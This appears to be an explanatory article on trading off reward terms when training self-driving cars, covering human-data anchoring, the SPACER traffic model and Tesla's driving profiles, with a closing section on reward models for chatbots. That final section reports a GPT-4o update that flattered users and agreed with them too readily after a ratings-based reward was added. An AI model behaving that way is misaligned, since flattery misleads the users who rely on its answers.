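Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled how often the car left the road. The reward penalises both equally, and it counts collisions whether or not the car is at fault. Judged by those penalties alone, the car became no safer if the failures don't overlap, since they then add up to 3.3% of scenes without the anchor and 3.4% with it.

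The improvement was mainly in things the reward doesn't measure. The reward is the same −1 for a scrape and a violent crash, yet the share of at-fault collisions in which the car's velocity changed by more than 15 miles an hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Serious injuries become much more likely at that level. In videos, the car with the anchor kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions. It took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene instead of 3.8, closer to the recorded drivers' pace.

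A car can learn these trade-offs from human data because people drive with intentions that the reward leaves out, such as arriving on time without rushing. Anchoring the car's behaviour to this data favours actions that people would take, even though no designer has stated the reasons for them. It also helps the car avoid conventions learned in self-play that fail with people.

The reward is still necessary because the anchor drives poorly on its own. When the 30-minute anchor drove the test car through recorded traffic, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in 37% of scenes, compared with 97% for the policy trained with both the anchor and the reward. Imitation alone needed far more data and still led to more collisions.

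Part of the increase in leaving the road may come from the human data and how the simulator represents it. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' movements, the simulator recorded a car leaving the road in 0.8% of scenes. When they rounded those movements to the steps available to the policy, the figure rose to 1.2%. A car that imitates such data more closely would also cross the mapped road edge more often. The researchers don't test this explanation.

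The results were worse in the 200 scenes where the test car's recorded path crossed other paths most often, such as merges and busy junctions. With 30 minutes to 30 hours of human data, the at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%. The rate was 4.9% for self-play without human data on the same training maps and 2.7% for imitation with 52 days of data, so most of the advantage over imitation disappeared.

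Some of these collisions were probably unavoidable, because recorded cars cut in abruptly and couldn't react. But Cornelisse and colleagues also blame their training scenes, which are short and contain few difficult interactions. They suggest training more often on situations the car handles poorly, or occasionally letting the anchor control the other vehicles.

### Using a larger model of human driving

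*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to create realistic traffic for testing self-driving cars. Its reference model is much larger and was trained on the full Waymo data set. It also sees the whole scene, while each simulated driver sees only its own surroundings.

SPACER uses the reference model in two ways. It adds a reward for each action that is higher when the model considers the action more likely:

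$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

It also penalises the divergence between the policy's action probabilities and the reference model's. The extra reward and this penalty encourage different behaviour. Suppose that in some situation 60% of people stay in their lane and 40% move over. The extra reward is highest for staying in the lane, so a driver that maximises it never moves over. The divergence is lowest when the driver also moves over 40% of the time. As in the earlier example of giving way at random, a reward for individual actions can't make a mixture of actions the only best policy.

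The experimental results are consistent with this reasoning. Chang and colleagues measured realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated drivers' speeds, interactions and positions with recordings. Realism was 0.70 with the task reward alone, 0.69 with the likelihood reward added, and 0.73 with the divergence penalty added instead. It rose to 0.74 when they removed the reward for reaching the goal but kept the divergence penalty and the penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The reference model apparently supplied enough information about where people go and how quickly without that reward.

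Even a weak reference model helped. One with a realism score of 0.64 led to policies that scored 0.73, so the policies weren't simply copying it. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained a policy that drove well from a weak reference model, using far less human data. But their aims differ, because SPACER has to reproduce the variety of real traffic, including its imperfections, while a car with passengers should avoid people's mistakes.

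Realism is also an imperfect measure of good driving. In one of Chang and colleagues' scenes, the recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated one drove straight on. This lowered the simulated driver's benchmark score, although driving on was acceptable. If sensor errors make a recorded car appear to hit something, simulated drivers that repeat the apparent collision score higher. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, the large imitation model scored higher for realism than the anchored policies but had more at-fault collisions.

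Even when nobody sets the weights by hand, someone has to choose whose driving the car should imitate. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the Waymo cars' own movements, partly because they couldn't vouch for the quality of the surrounding drivers. The car would presumably have learned different habits from thirty minutes of recordings of impatient commuters.

### Who should set the balance?

Of everyone affected by a drive, the passenger is the easiest to ask about trade-offs. Adjustable reward weights like Gigaflow's could let a passenger choose a driving style. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a network that also takes the collision penalty, the goal reward and λ as inputs, although they kept all three fixed.

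Tesla's driver-assistance software offers driving-style settings. One option let cars roll slowly through all-way stops when the software detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In 2022, after discussions with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to disable the option. Many human drivers also roll through all-way stops, so a car that learned from ordinary drivers might pick up the habit without any such setting.

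In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving profile called "Mad Max", with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than its "Hurry" profile. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said that it was in contact with Tesla about the setting, and that the driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws. Holding the driver responsible doesn't establish how assertive a manufacturer may make the car, and it wouldn't work for a driverless taxi, where the passenger has no controls and may be asleep.

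There is a good case for letting passengers choose how gently a car brakes or how much time they would give up for a smoother ride, because they bear most of the consequences. But following distance and speed near a crossing also put other people at risk, and those people haven't agreed to it. A regulator could set limits on both and let passengers choose within them, much as Censi and colleagues propose for manufacturers.

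Surveys and ratings could inform those limits but not determine them. Experienced drivers may prefer a speed that frightens pedestrians, and polling both groups would still require deciding how much weight to give each. Helou and colleagues leave open how best to combine learned models with the judgement of experts and regulators.

### The same problem in language models

Developers often train chatbots with the same logistic formula. People compare two answers to a question, a *reward model* learns a score that predicts their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly. Developers want the answers to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims conflict when someone asks for dangerous information, and a chatbot that avoided all harm by refusing every request would not help anyone.

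In 2022, Anthropic trained a single reward model on comparisons for both helpfulness and safety, so the balance between them depended partly on how many comparisons of each kind the data contained. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Training used the safety score for risky questions and whenever that score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This avoided a fixed weighting of the two scores, but someone had to choose the threshold.

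A combined reward can shift unnoticed. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users' ratings were evidence of what they liked, much as passengers' ratings would be, but people sometimes approve of an answer because it flatters them.
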